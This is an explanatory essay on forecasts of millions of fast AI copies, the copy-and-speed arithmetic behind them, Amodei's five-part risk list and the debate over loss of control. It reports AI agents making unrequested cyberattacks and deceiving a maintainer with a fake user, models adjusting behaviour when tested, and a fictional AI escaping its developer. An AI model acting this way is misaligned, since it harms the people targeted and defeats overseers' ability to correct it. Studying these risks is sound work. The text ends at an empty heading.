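# Scenarios of many AI systems working faster than people, and the risks they are said to pose

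## Many copies of one AI model, each working faster than a person

Several forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) assume that a company will train one very capable AI model and then run thousands or millions of copies at once, each thinking and writing at least several times faster than a person. The best-known name for this scenario, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. People who take the scenario seriously debate what the copies could do, who would control them and what might go wrong. Those who reject it tend to think that AI systems will not behave like a population of people. Much of the argument depends on how many copies there would be, how fast they would work and how skilled they would be. Published figures for the number of copies and their speed differ by factors of ten or a hundred, often because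 forecasters count different things.

### Why one training run yields many copies

A modern AI model is a large file of numbers called weights. During training, the developer runs text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. For a leading model, this takes tens of thousands of chips running for months. The owner can then load the same file onto as many machines as it has. A copy is one running instance of the model, with its own task and working memory.

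When a developer finishes training a large model, it already has the chips to run many copies of it. Steinhardt (2023), a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made this argument in *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, a forecast of a typical large model in 2030. The developer needs the chips during training because it runs many copies of the unfinished model side by side to get through the data in reasonable time.

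The size of the surplus depends on how much computation a model uses to learn from a token and to produce one. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that models read and write, and each averages about three quarters of a word. Learning from a token takes roughly three times as much computation as producing one. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 on some 300 billion tokens, which took enough computation to produce about 900 billion. Steinhardt estimates that people think at 380 words a minute, or about 505 tokens, which makes 266 million tokens in a year without sleep. The computation used to train GPT-3 could therefore produce roughly 3,400 years of thinking at human speed.

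The surplus grows with the amount of training data. Steinhardt expected the computing power used for training in 2030 to be enough for 1.8 million years of such work, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million. He thought this somewhat conservative, since a developer with a strong reason could find more chips and perhaps run ten times as many copies.

A few more terms recur in these forecasts. An agent is a copy that uses tools to take actions over many steps, unlike a plain chatbot, which only answers questions. Running compute, which engineers call inference compute, is the computing power used to operate a model after it has been trained. The speed multiple is how many times faster one copy thinks or writes than a skilled person. A bottleneck is a step that neither more copies nor faster ones can shorten, such as waiting for patients to respond in a clinical trial. Many of the forecasts also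 involve recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors.

### Amodei's definition and his 50 million geniuses

Amodei first defined what he calls powerful AI in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 and based his account of the dangers on it.

Powerful AI, as Amodei defines it, is a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It can use whatever a remote worker can, including video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. It works on tasks alone for hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when it needs to, as a good employee would. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The machines that trained it can run millions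 of copies, a number Amodei says matches the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. Each copy takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, except where the physical world or other software slows it down. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do.

Anyone with enough chips can meet this definition's requirements for speed and number of copies, but the skill it requires has to come from training. A model could run as millions of very fast copies and still fall well short of that skill.

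Amodei asks the reader to imagine that a literal country of geniuses appears somewhere in the world in about 2027. It has "say, 50 million people", all more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or technologist, and the reader is a national security adviser who must assess it. Amodei would worry about five risks. The country might pursue aims nobody intended (misalignment), people might use it for mass destruction (misuse), or a few people might use it to gain control that others cannot check (power concentration). It might also cause mass unemployment or extreme concentration of wealth (economic disruption), or change the world faster than institutions can respond (pace of change).

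Amodei uses the word "say" to introduce the 50 million as a supposition, not a calculation, and he refers only to millions in his definition. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’*, covered the essay for *Fortune* under a headline that presented the figure as Amodei's forecast that every AI cluster will have the brainpower of 50 million Nobel winners.

His speed figure is even less precise. His definition gives 10 to 100 times human speed, but his thought experiment has AI systems working "hundreds of times faster than humans". In the same sentence, he concludes that the country takes ten cognitive actions for each one of ours. The ten may be a net figure, after delays, but he does not explain the difference. If a government needs a month to agree on a response, a rival thinking at ten times human speed has the equivalent of ten months to prepare its next move.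 At 100 times it has more than eight years, and at 300 times it has 25.

### Where the idea came from

The idea is older than language models. In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at intellectual work could design even better machines, which is the original form of recursive self-improvement. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom estimated that at 10,000 times human speed, it would read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence gets its power from many lesser minds working together, as a scientific community does. The third form is a mind that is better in quality. Amodei's country has all three advantages.

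In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson described what a society of copies might look like. Its workers are emulations, software that reproduces particular human brains in detail. Hanson expected employers to make vast numbers of copies of a few hundred of the most productive people, and to run a typical copy at about a thousand times human speed. Because an emulation has a human mind, he could apply ordinary economics and sociology to its behaviour. Nobody can do the same for a language model, because its mix of skills doesn't match any person's.

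Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, applied the argument to trained models in "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined" (2022). He argued that whoever built the first human-level system could use the computing power that created it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. A population that large would endanger everyone else if it were hostile, he concluded, even if its members were no more capable than humans. Steinhardt's figure a year later, 1.8 million years, is at least a hundred times smaller. Steinhardt noted that Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson had also made higher estimates than his, and guessed that this was mainly because he expected developers to run short of human-written text.

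### Four scenarios side by side

Two later documents describe copies of a model doing AI research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Its chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence* describes millions of automated researchers working from about 2027. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose model Agent-3 becomes a superhuman programmer in March 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for such AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

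| Scenario and date | Copies | Speed multiple | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, June 2023, for 2030 | Enough computation for 1.8 million years of human-speed work | 5 (range 0.5 to 20); 125 at extra cost | Superhuman at coding, hacking and mathematics, worse than people at some other tasks |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024, for about 2027 | 100 million "human-equivalents" | 10 or more soon after, then 100 | Equal to expert AI researchers and engineers |
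| AI 2027, April 2025, for March 2027 | 200,000 | 30 | Equal to the best human coder, weaker at choosing what to research |
| Amodei, October 2024 and January 2026, for about 2027 | "Millions"; 50 million in the thought experiment | 10 to 100; elsewhere 10 and "hundreds" | Better than a Nobel winner in most fields |

The figures in the copies column measure different things. Steinhardt's 1.8 million is a total amount of work, which a developer could complete quickly or slowly depending on how many chips it has. He separately estimates that the training hardware could run about 1.5 million copies at once at human speed. Aschenbrenner's 100 million measures work per hour, so it already accounts for speed. *AI 2027* gives the number of copies running, but counts only automated researchers. Its companion *Compute Forecast* assigns them 6 per cent of OpenBrain's computing power.

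The scenarios can be compared by how many people, working at normal speed, it would take to do as much thinking as the AIs do at any moment. Steinhardt's scenario comes to 1.5 million. *AI 2027* also comes to 1.5 million, since its 200,000 copies do the work of 50,000 top coders at 30 times normal speed. Aschenbrenner's comes to 100 million, before any of the later speed-ups. Amodei's country comes to 500 million if each of its 50 million members takes ten actions for every one a person takes.

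The scenarios differ at least as much in how skilled the AI is. Steinhardt preferred to picture a "sped-up worker" with odd gaps in its abilities, and warned against picturing a "sped-up human". In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps its human engineers because Agent-3 lacks judgement about which experiments are worth running. Under Amodei's definition, the AI has no such gap for people to fill in work done at a computer.

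### The arithmetic of copies and speed

*Counting AGIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about artificial general intelligence (AGI), calculates the number of copies by dividing the computing power available for running them by the amount one copy needs. Both can be measured in tokens per second.

Take, for illustration, a cluster that produces 100 million tokens a second in total. If each copy produces 100 tokens a second, the cluster runs 1 million copies. If a person thinks and writes at 10 tokens a second, each copy has a speed multiple of 10, and the million copies do the thinking of 10 million people at any moment. They also work all 168 hours of the week, against about 40 for an employee, which is a further factor of 4.2. In full:

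worker-equivalents = (cluster's tokens per second ÷ one person's tokens per second) × (168 ÷ 40)

= (100,000,000 ÷ 10) × 4.2 = 42,000,000

The speed of a single copy does not change the total of 42 million workers. At 200 tokens a second, the cluster runs 500,000 copies with a speed multiple of 20; at 50 tokens a second, it runs 2 million with a multiple of 5. Doubling the size of the cluster doubles the total. If the copies have to wait for human colleagues outside office hours, the factor of 4.2 no longer applies and the total falls to 10 million.

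What a person's hour is worth in tokens matters far more, and it is the hardest input to measure. Aschenbrenner assumed 100 tokens a minute, "just a rough order of magnitude estimate", and Steinhardt about five times that. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), of the research group Epoch AI, tried another route in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*. They looked at software tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI models and records how long people need for the same work. On a task that takes a person an hour, OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. With the cluster and the copies as before, the choice of rate gives the following:

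| Basis for a person's rate | Tokens per second | Speed multiple of a copy | Worker-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner: 100 tokens a minute | 1.7 | 60 | 252 million |
| Steinhardt: 380 words a minute | 8.4 | 12 | 50 million |
| The illustration above | 10 | 10 | 42 million |
| Denain and colleagues: 100,000 tokens an hour | 28 | 3.6 | 15 million |
| Denain and colleagues: 1 million tokens an hour | 278 | 0.4 | 1.5 million |

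The answers differ by a factor of nearly 170 on identical hardware. In the last row, a copy still writes 100 tokens a second but is slower than the person it replaces, because it needs so many tokens to finish the job. A speed multiple that compares only rates of output can therefore greatly overstate how fast the model does the work. It can also understate it. For example, Denain and colleagues point out that GPT-5 translates a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would suggest.

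### Trading copies for speed

In practice, running each copy faster reduces a cluster's total output, which the formula treats as fixed however the owner divides it. To produce a token, a chip must read the model's weights from memory, and one reading can serve hundreds of copies sharing the chip. But the chip must also read every copy's working memory in each round, so each copy waits longer for its next token when more copies share the chip. With fewer copies, the rounds are quicker, but each reading of the weights produces fewer tokens.

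The AI 2027 forecast gives an example with 1,000 hypothetical chips of 2027 and a model of 10 trillion weights, which take up 5 terabytes. One chip can hold the weights and the working memories of 440 copies. To produce one token for every copy, the chip must read 16 terabytes. It can read 720 terabytes a second, so each copy produces 45 tokens a second. The 1,000 chips together run 440,000 copies. At the other extreme, the owner spreads each set of weights over ten chips and has only ten copies share it. The cluster then runs 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each, which is 30 times faster per copy, but its total output falls about fifteenfold, from 19.8 million tokens a second to 1.35 million.

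Steinhardt's general rule is that an owner can replace every k³ copies with one copy that runs k² times faster, which divides total output by k. With k = 3, the illustrative cluster would go from 1 million copies at ten times human speed to about 37,000 at 90 times, and its output would fall from 42 million worker-equivalents to 14 million. For a 30-fold speed-up, the rule implies that output falls by a factor of about 5.5, while in the *AI 2027* example it falls by a factor of 15. The loss of output for a given speed-up evidently depends a good deal on the design of the chips and the model.

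Aschenbrenner uses the same rule to go from about 5 times human speed to about 100 times and end up with 1 million copies, which works only if he starts from 100 million copies. His 100 million are human-equivalents, though. At five times human speed they amount to 20 million copies, and the trade would leave about 160,000. He expects most of the speed to come from automated researchers, which he thinks would begin by finding ways to run themselves 10 or 100 times faster. As precedent, he cites Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which came out a year after the original GPT-4 and ran about ten times faster, with similar scores on reasoning tests. If the automated researchers succeed, the trade-off between copies and speed matters much less, because total output grows too.

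### Estimates from real hardware

In October 2025, Denain and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day, or some 220 million a second, roughly twice the output of the illustrative cluster. At the speed of human thought, this equals the output of 80 million people working eight-hour days. Using the token counts from METR's tasks, it equals that of between 2.4 and 24 million people. Their combined estimate for OpenAI was 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. An older method, which divides a company's computing power by a guess at the computing power of a human brain, gives only about 100,000. All of these figures cover tasks that the model could already do, and the researchers said explicitly that OpenAI could not have filled 7 million jobs.

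Li and Bye (2026) made a newer, worldwide estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, based on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits production of AI chips. They projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027, worked out how many chips the memory allows and multiplied by the number of agents that one chip can serve. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a running list of the group's research, gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents at once on the most capable models. Running day and night, they would work as many hours a week as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same hardware would support about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, so an owner can run more agents by using a less capable model as well as by running them more slowly. Delays in building data centres could push these totals later than 2027.

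No single company would control all of this capacity. According to the same Epoch AI list, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing power in 2025. Denain and colleagues estimated that OpenAI used about 44 per cent of its computing power to run models and the rest for training and experiments. If both shares held for the chips in Li and Bye's count, the three companies could together run between 3 and 23 million agents on their best models. This is a rough estimate that combines figures from different years, but it reaches the "millions" in Amodei's definition, and for about the date he gave. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running agents had increased almost twice as much as raw computing capacity, which grew 2.6-fold.

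Li and Bye's employee figures are based on hours and do not account for speed. A speed multiple of 10 would raise 140 to 700 million to between 1.4 and 7 billion, so the total depends heavily on whether a fast copy really does an hour's work in six minutes. In April 2023 Steinhardt measured GPT-4 at 370 words a minute, about the pace of human thought, and the lighter GPT-3.5 Turbo at 1,200. By March 2026 the advantage depended on the kind of work. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) put a copy's output of code and documents at 10 to 100 times a person's, but found no advantage in ordinary desktop software, with its menus, mouse clicks and loading times. On OSWorld, a test of such work, the best agent of the time completed 72.7 per cent of tasks and people completed 72.4 per cent, but agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps. Amodei's definition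 includes mouse and keyboard work and allows that slow software may limit a copy's speed. On this evidence, copies using desktop software worked at human speed or below.

### What the count leaves out

Counting each copy as a worker overlooks the help it needs from people. Steinhardt guessed that his 2030 model would do several human working days' worth of work before someone had to reset or steer it, which would take several hours at five times human speed. If each of a million copies needs attention every five hours, people must handle 200,000 requests an hour. Agents can supervise other agents, but not yet very well. *My picture of the present in AI* reports that agents in very large set-ups sometimes become convinced of something false, such as that a task is impossible, and that they delegate poorly, giving over-specific instructions based on guesswork.

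Copies may also have the same ideas. Unlike a thousand chemists, who have each had a different education, a thousand copies of one model share the same training and differ only because of their instructions, their working memories and chance. This hardly matters when they work on unrelated tasks, but on one hard problem the thousandth copy may repeat what the tenth has tried, and a count of worker-equivalents then overstates the useful effort. Shared training also makes correlated failure possible, in which many copies go wrong in the same way at once.

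Other factors left out favour the AI systems. A developer can give what one copy has learned to all the others, which no employer can do with staff. Steinhardt estimated that a million copies learning in parallel would gather 2,500 human-equivalent years of experience in a day.

The number of copies also doesn't determine what they will try to do. In Amodei's scenario, the geniuses' motives could range from complete obedience to something "strange and alien". If all 50 million are obedient, the danger depends largely on who gives the orders.

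## The five-part list of risks and the reasoning behind it

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei presents the five risks as questions a national security adviser would ask about a country of geniuses. The first is whether the geniuses are hostile. If they follow orders, like mercenaries, the adviser asks whether terrorists could hire some of them, and then whether a dictator or a rogue company controls them all. The last two questions are whether the country could harm the economy even if it is peaceful, and whether rapid change could do damage by itself.

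Amodei asks most of these questions assuming reassuring answers to the earlier ones. He begins his chapter on destruction by supposing that the geniuses will not go rogue, the one on the economy by setting all the security risks aside, and the last by supposing that people have dealt with all the earlier risks. Power concentration fits this sequence less neatly. This risk presupposes that misalignment is solved, because a dictator needs obedient AI, but a dictator could seize power whether or not anyone had stopped the terrorists.

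The order is not a ranking. Amodei thinks people should probably worry a good deal more about someone seizing power than about small groups causing destruction, which comes earlier in the list. He also expects the risks to overlap, and having to deal with all of them at once is part of what daunts him.

### The five categories

Amodei calls misalignment "autonomy risks". He thinks the country of AI geniuses, divided among software, hacking, physical research, relationship building and statecraft, would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. Having no bodies would not stop the geniuses for long, since they could take control of robots and self-driving cars or pay people to act for them. The danger therefore depends on whether they would choose to take over. Amodei rejects the pessimists' view that training makes that choice inevitable, but he thinks training is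 unpredictable enough for some models to end up with persistent and destructive aims. He wants companies to train models to have a good character, study their inner workings, monitor them in use and publish the problems they find, and he wants laws for companies that won't.

In the case of misuse for destruction, the geniuses obey their users, and anyone can rent one. People with the skill to release a plague now rarely want to, and Amodei fears that AI could give that skill to people who do. Biological weapons worry him more than cyberattacks because they could kill far more people and are harder to defend against. He focuses here on individuals and small groups because they are the most numerous potential attackers and only one attack needs to succeed.

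Anyone trying to seize power has to overcome everyone else, so for this category Amodei looks at the strongest actors and those closest to AI. Today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse, but AI systems might never do so. He also fears conquest. If one country's military owned all the geniuses and no other country had anything comparable, he thinks the contest would resemble a war between humans and mice.

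Economic disruption covers two harms that could come with growth of 10 to 20 per cent a year. One is mass job loss, beginning with up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The other is extreme wealth, with Amodei expecting powerful AI to create fortunes in the trillions of dollars. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2 per cent of American GDP, equivalent to $600 billion today, and Elon Musk already had about $700 billion when Amodei was writing. Amodei argues that ordinary people have influence in a democracy partly because the economy needs their work, and that they could lose that influence if they lose their work.

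The last category, "indirect effects", is a catch-all for what might go wrong when a century of progress takes place in a decade. Amodei gives three examples:

- Biology could advance so fast that people live much longer, raise their own intelligence or run human minds as software. An attempt to make people cleverer might also make them unstable or hungry for power.
- AI could change daily life in unhealthy ways without anyone intending harm. People might become addicted to AI companions or join a religion that an AI invented. They might let an AI tell them what to do and say at every moment, and so lead a "good" life without freedom or pride in it.
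- People could lose their sense of purpose when AI does everything better. Amodei thinks they can find meaning without being the best at anything, but only if society stops tying self-worth to economic value.

Of these, only the example from biology is plainly about speed. People could become dependent on AI or lose their sense of purpose even if the technology arrived slowly.

### The tools of autocracy and who might use them

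Amodei describes four tools that could create an autocracy or make an existing one permanent. A government could command millions or billions of fully autonomous armed drones, enough to defeat any army and follow every citizen. It could use AI surveillance to break into computer systems, read the world's electronic messages and list everyone who disagrees with it, including those who have never said so openly. It could spread propaganda through personal AI agents that get to know people over years and gradually shape their opinions. It could also take strategic advice from a "virtual Bismarck", which would plan its diplomacy and wars and work out how best to use the other tools.

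He then ranks the actors who worry him from most to least dangerous, considering their access to AI, existing political power and any history of repression.

1. The Chinese Communist Party governs the country that comes second in AI, and it already runs a high-tech surveillance state, which it has used against the Uyghurs. Amodei says it has the clearest path to AI-enabled totalitarianism.
2. Democracies that are competitive in AI need some of these tools to defend themselves. But so few people can operate them that a government might get round the safeguards that stop it from turning its army and intelligence services on its own citizens.
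3. Non-democratic countries with large data centres mostly cannot train leading models. They could still seize the data centres and use the AI running there.
4. AI companies have the data centres, the models and the expertise, and some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users, whom they could try to "brainwash". They lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so much of what an autocrat would need to build would be illegal for them or at least very suspicious.

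The ranking depends heavily on how much weight each criterion gets. If access to AI were the only criterion, the companies would be at or near the top, since they train the models. By June 2026, Amodei was treating companies and governments more evenly and wrote that AI would soon be too capable to entrust fully to either.

He considers two reasons why all this might be less dangerous than it looks: nuclear deterrence and improving defences. He argues that deterrence might fail because powerful AI might find a way to locate nuclear submarines or attack the satellites that detect launches, and because there might never be a clear moment for a nuclear response to a takeover by surveillance and propaganda. He thinks defences will improve along with the weapons only for countries with comparably powerful AI, and the leader may pull further ahead by using its AI to build the next model. Even if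 several powers stay level, each could repress its own people.

He thinks democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He would forbid domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright. He finds autonomous weapons and strategic advice harder to judge, because democracies have legitimate uses for both. His main fear is that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

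### Remedies that work against each other

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei admits that the remedies conflict. Developers need time to make sure that AI systems will not turn on people, but if democracies take that time, authoritarian states may overtake them. Democracies need AI weapons and intelligence tools against those states, but could become tyrannies by using the same tools. Governments that overreact to the threat of bioterrorism could build a surveillance state. Job losses and extreme wealth could also anger people and make calm decisions about everything else harder.

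In January Amodei saw a partial way out of the conflict between care and speed. The United States and its allies would refuse to sell China advanced chips and the machines that make them, which would hold China back by a few years. Democracies could then use that lead to build AI more carefully. This works only if the export controls hold and the companies that benefit use the lead for safety rather than to get further ahead of one another. Amodei expected a common legal framework to ensure that they did, but he also complained that American policymakers had largely rejected even modest rules.

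### How Amodei's position changed during 2026

In January, Amodei wrote that stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company held back, its rivals would soon build it anyway, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would continue and nobody could make them stop. He asked for transparency laws requiring developers to disclose their safety practices and the problems they find. Stronger rules could follow if stronger evidence appeared.

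In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for binding tests. Independent evaluators would examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can with an unsafe aircraft. Amodei wrote that the risks "are clearly here". He had changed his mind mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how serious a threat leading models had become to computer security.

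He also said he had held back before because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a law might have missed the important ones. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own voluntary rules. He warned that a company that writes a fixed list of requirements in advance can easily spend 95 per cent of its compliance effort on items that turn out to matter very little.

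By September, Amodei wanted developers to slow down, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was an incident that alarmed him, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including one on the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

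Amodei also thought that developers could now make better use of extra time. When campaigners proposed a pause in 2023, he had not seen what anyone would do with it, because the models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 show the behaviour that researchers need to study, and he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Others in the industry were worried too. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter in July.

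At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a law, including a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors. He offered less new reasoning this time. The September plan was already under way, as Anthropic had begun working with independent evaluators inside the company. Everything was also happening faster, which made the trade-offs more acute. He still considered stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

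In January, the list of impossible things included "substantially slowing", but by November it no longer did. Much of this change follows from his initial promise to support stronger rules if the evidence of danger grew. But his January argument against slowing down was about competition, and more evidence of danger does not by itself make a competitor stop. In September he answered that governments would have to coordinate the slowdown, first among democracies and then, as far as possible, with authoritarian states. He acknowledged that it would be difficult to check whether those states complied.

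### The objection from commercial interest

Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies whose risks he is assessing. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. It raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

Two months earlier, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine but argued that it came second to his commercial ambitions, writing that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf thought all the September proposals would benefit Anthropic, since the government would make competitors adopt tests and audits that the company already carries out. He expected Anthropic to revise any proposal that got in its way.

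Karpf's main example was the plan to give independent evaluators desks inside AI companies. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answered that those supervisors are there because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. He thought the evaluators were closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. He argued that if the evaluators earn what Anthropic's engineers do, the money will come from people invested in Anthropic, and if they earn much less, they will end up applying for jobs there. Amodei had called on governments to require evaluators at other companies, and in November he made them one of his principles for a law. A legal requirement would meet much of Karpf's complaint about enforcement, but it would not by itself settle who pays the evaluators.

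The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, organised a broader attack on the day before the share sale. *The MisAnthropic Statement* declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Its signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reported the Center's three charges: that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, that in February it dropped its promises to pause even if competitors kept going, and that it has lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

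The February change is awkward for Amodei because his company gave up its own commitments to pause seven months before he called on the whole industry to slow down. Since then Anthropic has taken some steps alone, including a 14-day wait before a new model can help to improve the next one. In *AI*, a newsletter post citing Reuters, Parekh (2026) pointed out that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, so investors evidently did not expect the measures to cost much.

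Critics have also pointed to a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated privately to lawmakers and which leaked in October. It contained none of the September ideas about pace, which the company's head of federal affairs said were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that passing the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company said it would revise the bill after safety advocates protested.

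This does little to discredit the five categories. The signatories do not dispute Anthropic's warning that self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape human control. They object that the company is racing to build it first, and they disagree with him about whether Anthropic reduces those risks or adds to them. Commercial interest is more likely to have influenced his choice of remedies and his decision to put AI companies last among the four actors. It may also have influenced what he left out. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute has argued that Anthropic focuses too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm AI already does, such as chatbots' everyday errors.

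Amodei's reply, as he argued in September, is that if Anthropic built nothing, humanity would either lose the benefits of AI or leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers. He says that by taking part, the company can start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in it.

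In the November essay Amodei also conceded that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". This weakens his January argument that others would build powerful AI nearly as fast without Anthropic. If Anthropic's lead speeds up the whole field, the company is responsible for some of the haste he now wants to limit. His defence holds only if the safety practices that competitors copy are worth more than the time lost, and he has offered his own judgement of Anthropic's record as evidence that they are.

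## The cases for ranking loss of control first and for ranking seizure of power first

Amodei did not rank his five risks, but others have, and two of their rankings have well-developed arguments behind them. Some researchers put loss of control first. They point out that terrorists, dictators and ordinary employers all need AI systems that follow orders, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a very capable system will. Others put the seizure of power by people first. They expect developers to make AI fairly obedient, and they think it could give would-be dictators the millions of obedient workers they have always lacked.

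### Why training might produce systems that seek power

The best-known case for putting loss of control first is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their argument starts with how AI models are trained. Developers reward a model for success on many tasks and adjust its weights towards whatever produced the success. They do not write the model's aims into it, and they do not know what aims the new weights will give it.

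An AI system with more money, computing power and information will usually do better at almost any task, such as writing software, running a business or developing a drug, and it can do none of these if someone switches it off. Researchers call this overlap in what different goals require instrumental convergence. Training that rewards success at many different goals may therefore strengthen a general tendency to gain resources and avoid interruption. Developers can penalise this tendency when they notice it, but a system that hides it escapes the penalty.

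Training also rewards work that merely looks good. A person or another AI model grades each answer, so a system that can predict the grader's preferences has an advantage over one that just does the job. Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training models on people's ratings. According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, he and the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton now consider the method a temporary fix, because it teaches systems to get high scores rather than to help people.

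In September 2026 Christiano connected the two tendencies in a statement that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026). He wrote that reinforcement learning could lead agents to undermine human control, seek power and hide what they had done, in pursuit of goals that correlated with reward in training but differ from what people want. He thought recent incidents had shown that this was more than a theory. He later described one from a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub, then created a fake user to persuade the maintainer that the code was reasonable. The agent did this to complete its assigned challenge, so the incident is better evidence of ruthless methods than of a hidden aim.

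Yudkowsky and Soares expect hidden aims as well. They compare training to evolution, which favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food but produced people who buy sweeteners containing almost no energy. Nobody could have predicted the sweeteners from what evolution rewarded. Similarly, an AI system may end up wanting something only loosely related to what earned it rewards. This hardly matters while the system is weak, because doing its job is the best way to get what it wants. A system powerful enough to rearrange the world could pursue its wants directly, and Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason to expect people to survive.

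### Why a mistake might be permanent

Suppose a developer has two models. One is obedient, and the other has different goals but can predict that the developer will retrain it if this becomes obvious. Both behave well when tested. Their behavior would differ only if they had a real chance of taking control, and nobody can test that safely.

The problem is worse if models can recognise a test. Christiano says that they sometimes can, and that they already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for (quoted in Gibbs 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on the ground for years, but conditions in space are different and they cannot bring it back for repairs. An alignment method developed on weaker systems likewise has to work the first time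 on one strong enough to win.

Many fast copies make recovery harder. An employer who catches one dishonest employee can dismiss that person and rely on the rest, but copies of a model share the same weights, so a hidden aim in one is probably in all of them, whether or not they would act on it together. At 30 times human speed, a copy does two months' work in a weekend. By the time anyone finds the aim, the copies may be running inside thousands of organisations and may have helped to train the next model.

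Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a story about an AI called Sable. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, summarises it in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). Sable manipulates its own training to protect its aims and gets copies of itself out of the company. It then creates a virus, and people desperate for a cure give it computing power and access to physical resources. It uses these to make itself more intelligent, and eventually its robots and nanotechnology make the Earth uninhabitable.

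### The chain of successors in *AI 2027*

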